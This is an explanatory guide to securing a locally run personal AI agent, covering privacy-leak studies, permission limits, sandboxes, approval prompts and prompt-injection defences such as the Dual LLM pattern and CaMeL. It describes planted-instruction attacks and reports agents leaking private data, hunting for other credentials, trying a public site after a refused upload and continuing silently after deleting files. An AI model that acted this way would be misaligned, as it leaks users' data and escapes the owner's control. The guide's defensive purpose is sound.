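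Suppose a hosting company's email says that maintenance overran because a technician was in hospital. The maintenance time can go in a public issue, but the hospital stay can't, because the company mentioned it only to explain a delay to a customer. A filter that looks for passwords and card numbers would not catch the mention of the hospital stay.

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (*PrivacyFlow*, 2026) found 87 privacy failures in 240 tasks in a small trial with OpenClaw. The agent had completed the user's task in 67 of those 87 cases. When asked to forward a smart building's integration logs to an outside supplier, it included biometric data and records of who had entered restricted areas. When it invited an employee to a meeting about their dismissal, it revealed that the company had been secretly investigating them.

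A larger follow-up test had 986 sequences of about six tasks each, involving mail, a calendar, notes and social media. Each private fact had a hidden list of the people who were allowed to know it, and every task could be completed without telling anyone else. Six large models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. The rates for whole sequences are close to what we would expect if leaks in each task were independent, since 0.895⁶ is about 51%. Between 86% and 92% of the leaks came in tasks that the agent completed, so checking for task completion would not reveal them.

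Telling the agent to protect the user's privacy made little difference. Staab and colleagues tried this on three models, and the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it fell. Their remedy, PrivacyFlow, has the model plan before it acts. The model lists each piece of data it intends to share, notes where the data came from and who would receive it, and works out what the recipient could infer. It then trims the plan, blocks it or asks the user.

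PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with leaks by 53% to 80%, but the agents also completed less of their work. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it took 3.9 times as long, a serious drawback on a laptop. GPT-5.4 kept nearly every sequence free of unapproved leaks, but mainly by requesting the user's approval in 89% of tasks, which the simulated user usually gave. Staab and colleagues tested only large models, and the method depends on the model's own judgement.

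Agents protect social security numbers and credit card details much better than personal preferences and booking details, which are far more common in a mailbox. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks across applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details they were supposed to protect, compared with 29.4% of the social security numbers and 17.1% of the credit card details.

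The agents leaked private data in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. An ordinary user would see much lower rates, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked something. The comparisons between agents are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with Claude Code and 43.6% with OpenClaw, so the harness affects privacy as well as accuracy. Running each task five times raised the share that leaked at least once by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run understates the risk for a job that runs every night.

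### Can a small model judge what to share?

Small models did clearly worse than hosted ones in the most direct comparison, *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026). *MuPPET* gave models 562 workplace group chats. Each model spoke for one employee and had notes from that employee's private conversations, which mixed sensitive facts with useful ones. A note might link a health condition to a wish for a lighter schedule, for instance, and a good answer would mention the schedule but not the condition.

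The table gives the share of answers that leaked something private. The strict instruction is a paragraph of privacy rules, and the stepwise check makes the model reason through each piece of information before it answers.

| Model | No defence | Strict instruction | Stepwise check | Useful answers, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 54% | 28% | 70%, 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58% | 51% | 40% | 74%, 65% |
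| Qwen3 8B | 69% | 58% | 33% | 78%, 68% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% | 51% | 31% | 81%, 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 9% | 18% | 75%, 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 9% | 13% | 82%, 72% |

The strict instruction removed about four-fifths of the hosted models' leaks, but only 12% to 20% of the leaks from the small models in the table. The stepwise check helped the small models much more, though it made their answers less useful. In Staab and colleagues' tests, an instruction helped little even with large models, perhaps because it was more general or because their agents had to act as well as answer.

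Telling the small models who shouldn't learn the information wasn't enough either. When one version of the test named those people in the prompt, they leaked in 57% to 70% of group chats, compared with 23% and 27% for the hosted models. When only one person would see the answer, which is closer to writing an email, the rates were 41% to 64% for the small models and 10% to 14% for the hosted ones.

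Further questions to the models suggested that they leaked private information for different reasons. The Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The hosted models could usually say who should know what, but sometimes leaked the information anyway. Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that running a small model locally, which people often do for privacy, may increase the risk of disclosure.

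A low leakage rate can also mean that a model shares very little of anything. Sharma and colleagues had agents talk in pairs, with one agent in each pair representing a user with about 147 personal details on file. Qwen3 4B shared 45.6% of the details that the task required and 4.7% of those it should have withheld. Llama 3.1 8B shared 24.5% and 0.8%, respectively. Because these percentages count details rather than conversations, they look much smaller than those in *MuPPET*. Leakage rose up to threefold when the conversation went from one turn to six, and the Qwen models leaked more when they reasoned before answering.

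Training reduces leakage somewhat. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were trained to reason about contextual integrity. Their leakage on an earlier privacy test, adjusted for unhelpful answers, fell from 39–52% to 29–34%. None of these three studies includes a home-sized model from 2026, such as Qwen3.5 9B. Newer models may leak less, but owners have no published figure to rely on.

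A model that refuses to repeat a secret in its prompt can still leak information about it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a trained program can recover this information from the model's other output. The attacker first has to identify the model and study how it responds, which should be easier with a model that anyone can download. The simplest protection is to keep passwords and keys out of the prompt.

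### Sending a hosted model less

Many owners will still want a hosted model for the steps where a small one is weakest, such as planning and writing code. They then have to decide how much of the prompt the hosted model needs. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a small local model runs the job and sends difficult parts to a hosted one. The local model draws on the user's profile and earlier tasks to build each request, so it may include leftovers from an old task, details irrelevant to the new one, or an exact address where the city would do.

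Their program checks each request before it leaves the device. It holds back names, account numbers and similar identifiers, drops anything the hosted model doesn't need, and makes the rest less precise. For a dental appointment, the hosted model might receive only "dentist" and a neighbourhood. It returns a list of practices, and the local model narrows that list using the user's insurance and calendar. Deleting every name would not work, because a request to order cakes from Alice's Bakery makes no sense without the bakery's name.

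In 100 medical-booking tasks, the program cut the leakage of profile details from 17.7% to zero and an attacker's success at re-identification from 64.3% to 23.1%. It added a few seconds per request. The remaining 23.1% shows that a combination of details can still identify someone after the obvious identifiers are removed. The design covers only searches for options, and it does not address planted instructions or what the agent later sends to a clinic.

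A student project on Microsoft's community blog, *Building a Privacy-Aware Personal Agent with Microsoft Foundry Local* (November 2026), applies a similar idea to mail, calendars and documents. Its author, Yixuan Li, used Qwen2.5 7B on the device and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the hosted model. For each part of a job, the system works roughly like this:

1. The local model plans the step, and local tools fetch the evidence.
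2. Pattern-matching software, optionally with help from a local model, replaces names, addresses and other sensitive values with labels such as `PERSON_1`. The list that links labels to values stays on the device.
3. Fixed rules keep the step local if the redaction failed, if the text contains a critical secret, or if the job has used up its allowance of hosted calls.
4. Otherwise, a score based on the local model's confidence and the type of task decides whether to ask for help. The cut-off is 0.5, but the score isn't a true probability.
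5. The hosted model receives only the task's number and type, the redacted instruction and evidence, and rules such as "keep the citations".
6. The system rejects the reply if it contains private values or invented labels, or has lost citations, and uses the local answer instead. It puts the real values back into an accepted reply on the device.

The message to the hosted model has no field for the original documents, so the harness can't attach them by accident. The harness also falls back from the hosted model to the local one, which is safer than the reverse. Li reports that, in a test of 405 runs, selective use of the hosted model improved the quality of the work while the raw sensitive evidence stayed on the device.

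The test used synthetic data, three kinds of task and one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about a real mailbox, where people describe private matters in ways that no pattern covers. Redaction also leaves the meaning of the surrounding text intact. The sentence about the technician would become "Maintenance overran because `PERSON_2` was in hospital", and the hosted model would still receive most of the private information.

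Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles in a system called PAAC. The hosted model plans using only labels, while the device holds the data and carries out the steps. This suits a small model that handles single steps well but plans badly. The provider still learns what the user is trying to do, because its model writes the plan.

A simpler arrangement is to use a hosted model only to set up the agent. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by the Stanford group Hazy Research, describes a system that uses hosted models to find a good configuration and then runs locally. If the owner sets it up with invented emails, no real ones need to leave the machine. Hazy Research thinks local models can now answer most of the queries people send to personal agents.

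### Other people's data

A mailbox mostly contains messages from other people, often about themselves or someone else. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models protect such information, uses the term "interdependent privacy" for cases where one person's choices expose another's data. A user may be happy to let a hosted model read their own calendar, but a friend who wrote to them about a divorce has not agreed to let the model read that message.

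An agent that asks the user before sending a friend's information gets the user's permission but not the friend's. PrivacyFlow therefore treats sensitive information about other people as its most protected category, and its rules block high-risk sharing of it even when sharing would help with the task. In one leak from the trial with OpenClaw, the user asked the agent to share a volunteer's details, and it told a food bank coordinator about the volunteer's history of addiction recovery.

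Removing names protects other people less than it protects the user, because the recipient often knows those people. If the agent's reply to the hosting company mentioned "a technician in hospital", the technician's colleagues would know who it was.

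## Limiting tools, permissions and network access

A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it. Summer Yue reported that her agent went on deleting mail after compaction removed her instruction to wait. A limit in ordinary software doesn't depend on the model's compliance. If the harness has no function for sending mail, the model can still write a send_mail call, but no mail is sent.

Software limits fail too, usually because they block one route to an outcome and leave another open. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. The agent hadn't followed an explicit instruction in 56 of them, while weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218. In 77, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, the program that runs typed commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file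 with the read tool could still print it with a command. The reports illustrate how limits fail, but people chose to publish them, so they can't establish how often this happens. The backup agent could have the same gap, since removing send_mail achieves little while run_command can still reach the mail account.

### The eight tools

| Tool | Worst outcome | Can the owner undo it? | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
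| search_mail | Private subject lines or planted text enter the prompt | No | Search only recent messages |
| read_mail | A password reset link or planted text enters the prompt | No | Withhold messages that contain login links or codes |
| draft_reply | The user sends a bad draft without reading it | Yes, until then | Save the draft as a local file |
| send_mail | Private data goes to a stranger | No | Draft only, or a fixed list of recipients |
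| read_log | A password in the log enters the prompt | No | Read one named log file |
| read_repo | A key stored in the code enters the prompt | No | Read-only access to one repository |
| open_issue | Private data becomes public | Only partly, since people may have read it | Prepare the issue and wait for approval |
| run_command | The agent deletes files or sends out anything it can read | Often not | A fixed set of commands |

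Reading does no damage by itself, but the harness can't undo it. If the owner later wants the agent to tidy the inbox, the agent should get a tool that archives messages but not one that deletes them.

The safest fixed commands for `run_command` are a few named jobs that take no text from the model, such as `retry_backup` and `show_disk_space`. The harness stores the real command for each. In 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness had a filter that checked the text of a command but not its effect. To prevent deletion, such a filter has to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others. A list of permitted commands is better, but a permitted command can still do harm with the wrong arguments, and a model that is allowed to run Python can run anything.

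### What Gmail and GitHub separate

The mail or code provider can enforce a limit even if the agent gets around the harness. A program connects to an account with an access token, a password-like string that carries some of the owner's permissions. (It has nothing to do with the tokens a model reads.) Google's documentation lists the permissions a program can request for Gmail. These are the relevant ones, with the entries on moving mail from EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*:

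| Gmail permission | Read messages | Save drafts | Send | Archive or trash | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers only | No | No | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.compose | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The mail sub-agent needs only gmail.readonly. But Gmail has no permission for drafts alone, and a permission that allows archiving also allows sending. The harness therefore has to enforce "draft instead of send" and "archive instead of delete", unless the agent saves its drafts as local files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take.

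If an owner wants the agent to archive mail, a separate small program can hold the broader access token and offer only that function. The agent's commands must not be able to read the token. Ken Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026) reports that OpenClaw kept credentials in unencrypted files, which a command running as the owner could open. An agent may well look for credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens.

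GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, divides permissions more finely than Gmail does. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends "fine-grained" tokens, which the owner can limit to chosen repositories and set to expire. The owner also sets each of more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read and write (GitHub, 2022). An older "classic" token that grants access to private repositories covers every private repository its owner can access.

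Even so, a read-only token may not stop the agent from opening an issue. In *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, users report opening issues in public repositories with such a token, apparently because GitHub lets any user open an issue there. These reports contradict GitHub's instructions as the thread describes them, so owners should test their own tokens. A simpler solution is to give the agent a local copy of the repository and no GitHub token. The harness can keep the token and post the issue once the owner approves it.

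### Sandboxes and network allowlists

If the owner keeps run_command, a sandbox can limit what any command can access, regardless of how the command is written. The log sub-agent's sandbox might contain only a read-only copy of the backup log.

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. Zhong and colleagues found agents that deleted project files they had permission to change, and others that leaked credentials the owner had shared with the sandbox. Some owners also weaken the sandbox by accident. Huang warns against sharing too many folders with it, or giving it access to the control socket of Docker, a common program for running sandboxes. A command that can reach that socket can control the whole machine.

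In 41 of the reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate jobs, such as running a project's tests, or left the wrong files exposed. When the sandbox blocks a command, some harnesses offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off. OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a more precise setting that makes named secret files unreadable while the rest of the folder stays writable.

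A sandbox also doesn't check the content of what the agent sends to an outside service. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a program that enters students' grades, where the operating system can't check whether a grade is correct. Similarly, it can't distinguish a harmless issue from one that quotes a private email.

A network allowlist contains the only internet addresses the agent may contact. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw with such a list. If the agent tries any other address, NemoClaw intercepts the request, and the operator decides whether to permit it. The default list includes GitHub, the messaging service Telegram, the npm library of software packages, and the hosted models of Anthropic and NVIDIA.

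The default list would stop an agent from sending mail to an attacker's website, but the agent could still send the same data in a public GitHub issue or a Telegram message. The backup agent needs only Gmail and GitHub, or only Gmail if it works from a local copy of the repository. Removing the hosted models from the list also prevents the harness from silently switching to one when the local model fails.

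Rate limits restrict how often a tool can run. If the harness archives at most 20 messages a day, an agent that picks the wrong messages can misplace 20, rather than the whole inbox, before the owner looks at the daily summary. A rate limit doesn't stop the agent from sending a single email with the wrong attachment, so it suits actions that each do little harm.

### OpenClaw's settings

OpenClaw's documentation warns against giving tools to a small model. For owners who do so anyway, it recommends read-only tools, a sandbox for every session, minimal file access and strict allowlists. It also tells them to turn off web search, web fetching and the browser unless they tightly control what the agent reads through them.

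OpenClaw doesn't start with these restrictions. Sandboxing is off by default, and OpenClaw's own description is that commands run on the host machine "without prompts". This is meant for one trusted user, but it also applies when the agent reads a stranger's email. Three other details are easy to miss:

- With the sandbox off, the automatic setting for where commands run chooses the owner's machine. If the owner explicitly chooses the sandbox and none is available, the command fails, which is safer.
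- Agents can send messages to one another by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. A mail-reading agent with few tools can therefore pass text to one with many.
- OpenClaw can start a separate session for each Gmail message, but that session keeps the agent's usual tools and folders.

Even when the sandbox is on, the gateway and any tool the owner has marked as "elevated" run outside it. OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but says it limits the damage when a model "does something dumb". Before connecting a mailbox, it is worth running `openclaw sandbox explain` and `openclaw security audit` to see which restrictions are in force.

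### Undo and stop controls

Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the owner recovered the files, the loss was permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to reverse in 31%. Owners can't count on the agent to report a problem, because in 68% of the cases with a known reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Backups help only if the agent can't change them, so they should be on a machine or account it can't access. Programmers often rely on Git, which keeps a project's history, but that history is in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. In the backup example, last night's backup failed, so the newest files have no copy and letting the agent run commands freely is riskier than usual.

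Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and reverse it. In 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. A small model might detect fewer of the side effects, but the user can still review the changes before accepting them. YoloFS can't unsend an email or undo the exposure of a password to the model, so it requires the user's permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

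The owner can stop an agent that ignores chat messages by ending the harness's process, which prevents all further tool calls. If the owner is away from the machine, they can use a phone to revoke the agent's access tokens on the provider's website. Auth0, a company that makes login software, recommends preparing such a "kill switch" in advance. Neither method can recall messages the agent has already sent.

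The harness can also stop the agent automatically. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an automated check can refuse risky actions, and the harness halts the model after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is there to ask, the harness ends the process. A limit on refusals would suit a small model, which may repeat a refused call many times.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which limits an agent needs. Until models can reliably resist planted instructions, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

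- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three and can't start a new session, the agent needs supervision from a person or some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader because C includes any change, so an agent that could delete an inbox but send nothing would have all three.

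The backup job also has all three, since it reads mail from strangers, the mail is private, and open_issue changes the project's list. Dividing the job between sub-agents doesn't change this, because the orchestrator still passes text between them. An attack can still get from A through B to C, which is Meta's underlying concern.

The owner could remove any one of the three:

| Property removed | What the owner changes | What remains difficult |
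|---|---|---|
| A | The harness passes on only verified mail from the hosting company | Outsiders can still put text in the log, and someone could take over the company's account |
| B | The hosting company's notices go to a separate mailbox, the only one the agent can read | The log and the code may also be private |
| C | The agent prepares the issue and the owner approves it | The owner has to read it properly |

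Removing C is easiest because the job has only one action that changes anything. Using the separate mailbox as well would mean that less private data could leak if the owner approved a bad issue. Meta adds that the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes, and that a design that follows it can still fail if the user confirms a warning blindly.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% reported in an earlier article. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate is not alarming in itself. But in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

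Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was only about 17% even early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

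For a home user, the automated check isn't a simple replacement. It ran on a hosted model, so the owner would have to send each request and tool call to an outside server for review. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A local version would probably do worse, because small models are weak at judging agents' work.

Non-programmers do somewhat better, at least in a short test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

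| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved routine actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably welcome. When that call is excluded, people who decided on every action still approved 32% of the unrequested ones.

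Cutting the number of prompts almost in half didn't make people more careful. People who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The "never" rules worked every time. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, if the owner already knows that the agent should never send mail, a "never" rule is much safer than a prompt.

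### What a useful prompt shows

Many approval prompts don't give users enough information to make a good decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. The command may look routine but run a script whose contents the user can't see.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study of 80 volunteers, that more information helps people decide whether to approve an agent's request. Each volunteer saw one kind of prompt and made 12 decisions, six of them about requests they should have refused. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are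 both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence that states the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

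Adding the extra facts reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 32.5%. The further improvement from stating the effect could be chance. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they were more alert than ordinary users would be because half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

Software practitioners' views in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that a prompt should also show whether the user can reverse the action. For the backup job, a good prompt might look like this:

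```text
Create an issue in: backup-scripts (PUBLIC, anyone can read it)
Title:    Backup failed at 02:14
Text:     The server refused the connection. The hosting
          company had started maintenance at 02:00.
Based on: backup.log, line 1182
          email "Planned maintenance" (private)
You said: "...check whether the hosting company wrote
          about it, and open an issue."
Undo:     You can delete the issue, but people may
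          already have read it.
```

The harness should write the sentence about a call's effect from its own records, because a deceived model could describe a harmful action as harmless. Before running the call, it should also check that the call hasn't changed since the owner approved it. In the design that Hossain and colleagues tested, the harness tracks which files and messages each new file came from. That design detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions, so an owner who relied on the sentence about the effect would still miss some.

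A refusal needs to cover what the user meant to prevent as well as the particular tool call. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents typically look for another way after a refusal. Anthropic describes a case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. If the owner refuses to let the agent file an issue because it reveals too much, the harness should end that part of the job.

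### What still runs unattended

The obvious objection is that an agent under all these limits isn't worth having. If the owner has to approve every step, they may as well read the log themselves. But in the backup job, most of the steps need no approval:

| Part of the job | Runs unattended? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log | Yes | One file, no changes |
| Search and read mail | Yes | gmail.readonly, recent messages only |
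| Read the backup script | Yes | A local copy of one repository |
| Run the backup again | Yes | A fixed command, once a night |
| Write the issue and any reply | Yes | Saved as local files |
| Publish the issue | No | One approval |
| Send the reply | No | The user sends it |

Four of the five tool calls in the successful run don't need the owner's approval. The model can work overnight, even if it is slow, and the owner finds a diagnosis and a finished issue in the morning. If the backup fails twice a month, the owner reads two prompts, rather than the ten they would read if every call required approval. If only the owner can see the project's issue list, even publishing could run unattended, since a bad issue would do little harm.

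The limits are harder to set when a job changes from day to day. Zhong and colleagues found that fixed rules, too loose or too strict, contributed to 130 of their 290 reports, and Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new ability needs its own settings. Both sources concern programming agents, whose next task may need almost any file. A nightly check of one log needs the same few files each time, so the agent's owner can set the limits once. Fixed limits work just as well for watching an inbox for urgent messages, a chore people still use OpenClaw for, if the agent can alert only its owner.

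For some jobs, though, the objection holds. An agent that can't run new commands can't fix an unfamiliar fault on the server, and one that can't send mail can't settle a billing dispute overnight. People who want an agent to do these jobs need a model they can trust with broad access, and the tests of small models give little reason to choose a small one.

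## Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

Permission limits reduce the harm an agent can do after planted text has misled it. Some designs also keep that text away from the model that chooses the actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, base their designs on the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable protection, so an agent that follows any of their designs can't do some of the jobs an unrestricted agent could.

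### A reader that fills in a form

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner has the tools and sees the user's request, but never sees untrusted text. A reader sees the untrusted text but has no tools. Both can be sessions of the same small model. In the backup job the orchestrator is the planner, and the mail check might go like this:

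1. Ordinary code fetches the 60 messages from the past 24 hours and numbers them.
2. The reader gets the messages and a form with three fields.
3. The reader fills in the form, and code rejects any value the form doesn't allow.
4. The orchestrator gets the form and never sees a message.

The protection depends on what the reader may return. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a reader without tools that summarises untrusted content for the main agent. But suppose a stranger sends an email that looks like a notice from the hosting company and tells customers to include their server settings when they report a problem. The summary might be:

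```text
Maintenance began at 02:00. Customers should include their
server settings when they report a problem.
```

The orchestrator may then follow that instruction when it writes a public issue. A form has no room for that sentence:

```json
{"message": 17,
 "status": "maintenance",
 "start": "2026-12-05 02:00"}
```

Suppose code accepts only a form with three fields: a message number from 1 to 60, one of four statuses (maintenance, outage, billing or unrelated) and a time in the past 24 hours, to the minute. The form can then be filled in 60 × 4 × 1,440 = 345,600 ways, fewer than the 456,976 possible strings of four letters. Even an attacker who controlled every field couldn't fit an instruction into it.

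Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues developed this version of the design in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). Their reader may return only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They also limit the length of any list it returns, because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence. The log and the repository would need their own forms, since outsiders can put text there too.

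The attacker can still make the reader fill in false values. A fake notice could make it report maintenance when the real cause was a full disk, or planted text could make it mark the genuine notice as unrelated. The orchestrator would then open an issue with the wrong cause. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception. The message number helps a little, because code can look up message 17 and reject it unless it is verified mail from the hosting company.

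They tested the design on three kinds of agent, each with a planted instruction in the material it read:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, without and with the form | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Arranging meetings by email, GPT-4o | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

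The form had no drawback for arranging meetings, because the planner needed only a list of proposed times from the emails. It worked less well for bug reports, because much of their value is in the explanation, which the reader had to reduce to a category, file numbers and line numbers. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a form that worked for bugs. Finding out when maintenance began is more like arranging a meeting, but explaining an unfamiliar fault in the backup program is more like fixing a bug, and a form would probably leave out something important.

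### A plan fixed before any data is read

Another design lets the planner write a list of actions before the agent reads anything, and the harness allows nothing else. For the backup job the list might be:

1. Read last night's entries in backup.log.
2. Search the mail for notices from the hosting company and read the latest.
3. Read the backup script.
4. Open an issue in backup-scripts with the findings.

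A planted instruction to forward mail would fail, since send_mail isn't on the list. But planted text can affect the contents of a permitted action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends the user's schedule to a manager. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's text in any way. In the backup job, planted text could get the agent to copy private details into the public issue without departing from the plan.

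Broad tools also weaken a fixed plan. If the plan includes a command that finds files and another that moves them, an attacker could use planted text to get sensitive files moved to a shared folder. A fixed plan also suits only jobs whose steps are predictable. It works for "find out why the backup failed" but not for "fix whatever is wrong", because the right commands depend on what is in the log.

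### CaMeL

CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that CaMeL fixes a flaw in the original planner-and-reader design. In that design, if the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the planner has to get the address from the reader because it doesn't read the notes itself. Text planted in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address, which the planner then passes on without seeing it.

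CaMeL works in four steps:

1. The planner sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the reader.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may see it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
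4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

A simplified program for the backup job could be:

```python
log = read_log("backup.log")
cause = ask_reader("Why did the upload stop?", log)
found = search_mail("maintenance", since="2026-12-04")
mail = read_mail(found[0])
notice = ask_reader("When did maintenance start?", mail)
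open_issue(title="Backup failed",
           body=cause + notice, labels=["backup"])
```

Here `notice` comes from an outsider's private email, and the issue's body inherits that tag. If the policy allows only public information in a public issue, the interpreter would still stop at the last line and ask the user for approval, but the harness could show exactly which email the text came from. Willison worries mainly that someone has to write and maintain these policies.

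The tags can also miss a variable's dependence on a secret, which leaves gaps in CaMeL's guarantee. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL tags a variable when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when such a step leaves it unchanged. A program can therefore use an unchanged variable to reveal whether an account balance is above some amount, and CaMeL will let the program send an email that depends on that variable. This seems hard for an outsider to exploit, because the planner writes the program before the agent reads any outside text.

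Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. When the developers of a rival system reran it for *SecureClaw* (2026), it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks, so a task score means little unless the checks were on.

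### The catalogue of patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which include the designs above. The backup examples here are not theirs.

| Pattern | In the backup job | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a fixed command, such as `retry_backup`, and never sees the result | Nothing, but the model can't diagnose anything |
| Plan, then execute | The harness allows only the listed actions | Change the text of the issue |
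| Map-reduce | A separate session reads each email and answers yes or no, and code collects the answers | Change the answer for its own email |
| Dual LLM | The reader stores the notice under a label, and the planner uses the label without seeing the text | Change the stored text |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless a policy stops the call |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model words its answer | Affect the choice of action, but not the answer's wording |

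Context minimisation is meant for text planted in the request itself, such as something the user pastes from a web page. Map-reduce fits a mailbox well. If the model already judges each message separately to avoid missing one, the owner only needs to restrict each answer to yes or no and take away the model's tools. One malicious email then can't affect how the model judges the others.

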